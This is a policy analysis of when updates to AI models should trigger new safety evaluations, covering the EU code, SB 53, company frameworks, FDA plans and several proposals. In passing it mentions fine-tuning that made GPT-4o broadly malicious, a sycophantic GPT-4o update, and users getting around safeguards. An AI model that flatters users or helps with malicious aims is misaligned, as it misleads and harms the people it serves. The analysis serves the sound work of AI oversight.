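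A size trigger compares the computing power used to train an update with the amount used to train the original model. The developer can calculate this before testing anything, and the result is hard to dispute. But computing power is a poor guide to risk. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly malicious with 6,000 training examples. If each example had 500 tokens and the original model had learned from 15 trillion (both figures are invented), the extra training would have used about one five-millionth of the original computing power. Adding a new system prompt, filter or tool uses no training computing power.

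A behaviour trigger requires a full evaluation when scores on a fixed set of quick tests move by more than an agreed amount. It applies whatever caused the change. However, the developer has to run the quick tests after every update, and the tests only detect changes in what they measure.

Under a component trigger, any change to a listed part of the system requires a new evaluation, whether or not anyone has measured an effect. This covers changes that involve no training, but it treats a corrected typo in the system prompt the same as a complete rewrite. It also misses unintended changes, such as the hosting bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025.

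A time trigger requires a new evaluation every few months. It limits how long small changes can build up and also catches changes outside the model, such as new ways users may have found around its safeguards. But the model can change many times between evaluations. In six months, OpenAI's chat-latest alias would typically get four new snapshots, while Cursor's Composer could go through nearly 900 versions.

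The version an update is compared with matters for size and behaviour triggers, just as it does for non-inferiority tests. Suppose a developer re-evaluates its model after a fourfold increase in computing power, and each update raises computing power by 10%. The 15th update would trigger a new evaluation if the increase were measured from the last full evaluation, but no update ever would if it were measured from the previous version.

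### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines all four kinds. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. For each of these models, the developer gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

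The developer has to update that report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". One of the code's examples is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or *affordances* (roughly, what the model has the means to do). Such a change could come from "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Other examples are:

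- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss, even if it involved a similar model
- evidence that the original tests were misleading, or much better test methods.

If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply. If the change has another cause, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the assessment and update the report.

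For a company's most capable models, the code also requires an updated report at least every six months. The company can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on every systemic risk. Between full assessments, the company runs quicker tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. These can depend on time, training compute or how many people have access to the model, among other things.

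The code requires the developer to list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and to update the report if one of them occurs. For instance, a developer could write that its argument assumes the model can't run code on a user's computer. A later update that added this ability would then clearly require a new assessment, and staff would have less room to argue that the change was minor.

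The code's main weakness is the word "material", which it doesn't define with a number. The code also covers models rather than whole systems, although under it developers should consider the surrounding software where they can foresee it, and include the system prompt in the report. Outsiders may never see the report, because a developer can send it to the AI Office through a secure channel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Office will review the code at least every two years.

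### The one-third threshold

The EU's best-known number for model changes doesn't apply to the developer's own updates. It comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which deal with what happens when one company modifies another company's model. The second company takes on a provider's legal duties for the modified model if

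computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original

If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

This is a very high threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach it at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computing power, so a fixed number would have treated large and small models differently. The threshold is a sensible way to decide who has to meet the paperwork requirements, but it would be a bad way to decide what to test, since much smaller changes can weaken a model's refusals.

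When the original developer changes a model, the guidelines treat every version produced after the start of the main training run as the same model, including fine-tuned and compressed versions. A developer therefore can't escape its duties by renaming a model, and it doesn't have to start again after each update. It must keep assessing risks throughout, but the guidelines don't specify how much change requires a new test. They also aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

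### California's SB 53

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

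The section doesn't specify how much modification is substantial. Instead, each large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A company could therefore choose a narrow definition and comply with it. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, and their reports can be limited to basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

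The law also requires a large developer to disclose summaries of the assessments it made under its own framework, but it doesn't require testing or list tests that a modified model must pass. Its time trigger applies to the company's internal use of its models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

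Companies and critics already disagree about compliance when a model is plainly new. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Outsiders would find it much harder to bring such a complaint about an unannounced update, because they would first have to show that the model had changed.

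The law's scope may change. National Law Review notes that every year the state must review the law's definitions of covered models and developers, and the California Department of Technology took comments for the 2026 review until 1 June.

### The companies' own frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements (version 2, October 2024). Anthropic measured those improvements in months because it had no good way to measure their effect directly.

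Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess its models and safeguards together, and outside experts review them in some circumstances. This suits a company with several models that change often, because one report can consider their combined risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, says the reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had already reached version 3.4 by 8 July, so anyone checking whether the company followed its rules needs to know which version applied on the day of an update.

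OpenAI has two frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) describes one of them, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The second version, from April 2025, covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include significant new features and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. The second example is partly circular, since OpenAI has to test an update to find out whether the gain is unexpectedly large.

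In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its official framework under California's SB 53 and its public summary for the EU code. Using one document for both makes sense, but the criteria for updates differ. SB 53 considers whether the developer has substantially modified the model, while the EU code considers whether the old safety argument still holds. Giving the model a new tool could undermine that argument without modifying the model.

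Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions describe early-warning tests, with an alert level set low enough that the company should notice before a model becomes dangerous. Whether the warning comes in time depends on how much a model can improve between tests, so a company that speeds up its updates also has to test more often or lower the alert level.

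### Advance approval for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices. It traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms and required a new review for each significant change. Feng and colleagues point out that this wastes one of the main advantages of machine learning, that software can improve as it collects more data.

In 2019 the FDA proposed that a manufacturer could describe its planned changes in advance, along with the procedure for making sure that each one was acceptable. Once the FDA had approved both, the manufacturer could release those changes without further review. Congress gave the idea a legal basis in 2022, under the name *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

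1. a description of the planned modifications
2. a protocol stating how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results it must achieve
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission, and the plan can't extend the device to a new intended use.

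ContaCT, a device that Feng and colleagues discuss, checks brain scans for blocked blood vessels and alerts a specialist. In the study behind its approval, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. A plan for updating it could allow the manufacturer to retrain it on more scans if neither score fell by more than a set margin on new patients. Adding information from patients' medical records would need more care, because what doctors record changes over time.

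Advance approval gives manufacturers an incentive to make the list of planned changes as broad as possible. Feng and colleagues' simulations also showed that testing each version only against the previous one can allow bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approved updates. The protocol should therefore also name a fixed reference and an error budget.

Such a plan suits a general-purpose model much less well. ContaCT does one task and has two main scores, and specialists can judge whether its result was right. ChatGPT has no comparable list of uses, and many of its answers have no agreed correct result. No regulator in the EU or California approves updates to general-purpose models in advance, so a developer that wrote such a plan would be approving it itself. The nearest equivalent is the EU code's list of conditions under which a safety argument fails.

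Plans could still work for updates that are meant to leave behaviour unchanged, such as compressing a model, making it faster or moving it to new chips. The developer doesn't have to predict every use, because it can run a non-inferiority test in every safety category. A plan is much less useful for an update that is meant to change behaviour. Someone has to judge whether the new behaviour is better, and nobody can write that judgement into a plan before seeing the behaviour.

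### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace phrases like "material change" with three triggers, each of which leads to a different duty.

| Trigger | Examples of what sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
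| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts differ by more than a calibrated amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools, document retrieval, thinking budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | Log the change within a fixed period |

This proposal's best feature is that it matches the work each trigger requires to the strength of the evidence for a change. Logging a system prompt edit takes minutes, so it is reasonable to require it every time. A full evaluation takes weeks, and the developer has to do one only when there are signs of a serious change. The log would also help outsiders, who could compare its dates with changes they had detected.

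Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative and leave open which behaviours matter and how to calibrate the limits. Suppose a change of two percentage points in the refusal rate triggers a full evaluation, and the model refuses 95% of the requests on the test. With 500 prompts per version, two runs of the same unchanged model would differ by at least two points about 15% of the time. With 5,000 prompts, this would happen about once in 200,000 comparisons. A regulator that set only the threshold would therefore let the developer determine, by choosing the size of the test, how often chance alone triggers a full evaluation.

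The list of components in Abraham and Bucknall's trigger also omits compression, which they count as a change to the model itself. A host that switched to lower precision would therefore have to report the change only if it affected the benchmarks or the drift measure. Including compression in the list would add almost no work.

Their own main worry is gaming. Once results on a set of prompts determine whether a company has to do an expensive evaluation, the company has a reason to keep the model's behaviour stable on those prompts and let it change elsewhere. They suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but expect this to only reduce the problem. Rotation would also mean running each new set of prompts on a frozen reference. The component trigger is harder to game because it doesn't depend on a score, although a company could still leave changes out of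 the log.

The proposal applies most directly to models that a company hosts. When a developer publishes the weights, other people can modify the model without telling anyone.

### Lighter treatment for minor updates

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, sorts updates by type. It draws on research by The Future Society and covers 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, for example by adding features or making the model available to more people. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

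The article proposes a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to a new platform. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools could get a simplified assessment or none. Part of the argument is that businesses will rely more on AI models if they can trust updates, and that developers shouldn't avoid useful fixes because of the paperwork.

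Even this lighter rule would be demanding. If 61% of those 143 updates had needed a comprehensive assessment, each of the five companies would have had to do about one a month. "Could increase risk" is also a very broad category. The article's examples of updates needing a comprehensive assessment include longer answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. The iPhone app gave more people access, which may matter for some risks, but repeating a test of whether the model helps with bioweapons would probably have produced the same result.

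The more serious problem is that a developer classifies an update before it knows all the effects. The article opens with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI might well have classed as a minor improvement to the model's personality. It is reasonable to exempt minor updates from long evaluations, but not from quick safety tests, which are the main way to find out that an update was misclassified.

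### Human trials twice a year

Some tests take too long to complete before releasing any update. A post from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, draws lessons from a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 people to two groups, one that could use AI models and one that could use only the internet. They spent eight weeks on tasks similar to the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. There were some signs that AI helped with individual steps, but it didn't significantly raise the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

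Benchmarks had suggested a larger effect than the trial found, and the result surprised most experts and forecasters. OpenAI's o3, for example, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. Companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. The post therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check how well the benchmarks predict real effects. Developers would continue to run the benchmarks on each release.

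This trigger is based on time, but the trial has an unusual purpose, which is mostly to check whether the benchmark measures something important. If benchmark scores rise by ten points between trials, the latest trial gives some idea of whether that increase matters.

A trial of people working with and without AI couldn't replace comparing one version with the next. If 5% of people could finish the tasks without AI, a trial with 153 people would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% with AI. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% after an update would take about 1,100 people in each group.

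The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. According to the post, finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so it would be practical and fairly cheap to test a frozen reference alongside the newest model. Both would have to stay unchanged for the whole trial, and the newest model might be out of date by the time the results came out.

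The post limits the proposal to releases that the company can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, although the risk will have been higher for a few months. It can't do that after publishing the weights. Trials may also underestimate the danger, since people take time to learn to use AI well. In this trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although pictures of an experiment could have helped the AI find mistakes.

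### Five updates under each rule

The table applies these rules to five common updates, assuming that the original developer makes the update and that the model is large enough for both laws to apply. The entries are interpretations of the laws, since no court or regulator has ruled on such cases.

| Update | EU code: full assessment before release | One-third threshold | SB 53: new report | Three-part proposal | OECD.AI article | Advance plan |
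|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | If the effect is material | No | Probably not | Log it | Simplified or none | Good fit for small edits |
| Lower numerical precision | If the effect is material | No | Developer decides | Nothing, unless tests show a change | Simplified or none | Good fit |
| Personality update | If propensities change materially | No | Developer decides | Update the documentation if answers drift | Simplified or none | Poor fit |
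| Routing change | If the effect is material | No | Probably not | Log it | Unclear | Good fit if both models passed the same tests |
| New tool | Probably | No | Developer decides | Log it | Comprehensive | Poor fit |

Under the three-part proposal, any of the five would also need a full evaluation if it set off the capability trigger. Time triggers would eventually cover most of them. Anthropic could discuss them in its next Risk Report, and the EU code's six-month rule would cover a company's most capable models unless an exception applied.

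Adding a new tool is the easiest case to decide, because the EU code gives additional tools as an example and the OECD.AI article would require a comprehensive assessment. A model that could only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry one out once it can run code, and earlier tests without the tool would not have measured that ability.

The personality update is the hardest case. Both laws concern the gravest risks ("catastrophic" in SB 53, "systemic" in the EU code), so a model that became more flattering might not need a new assessment under either, however much it changed. For the April 2025 GPT-4o update, a drift trigger would probably have detected the change in the model's answers. A capability trigger would have led to a full evaluation only if the fixed safety test had measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch tests did not.

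Developers can easily underestimate routing changes because every model involved may already have passed its tests. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's fallback model in July 2026, the change affected people who had reached their usage limits, and these people are likely to be heavier users than average. A fallback model can have a good average score and still do badly in the long conversations that lead people to it. For a routing change, the developer should repeat the tests most relevant to the users it is moving, starting with long conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance.
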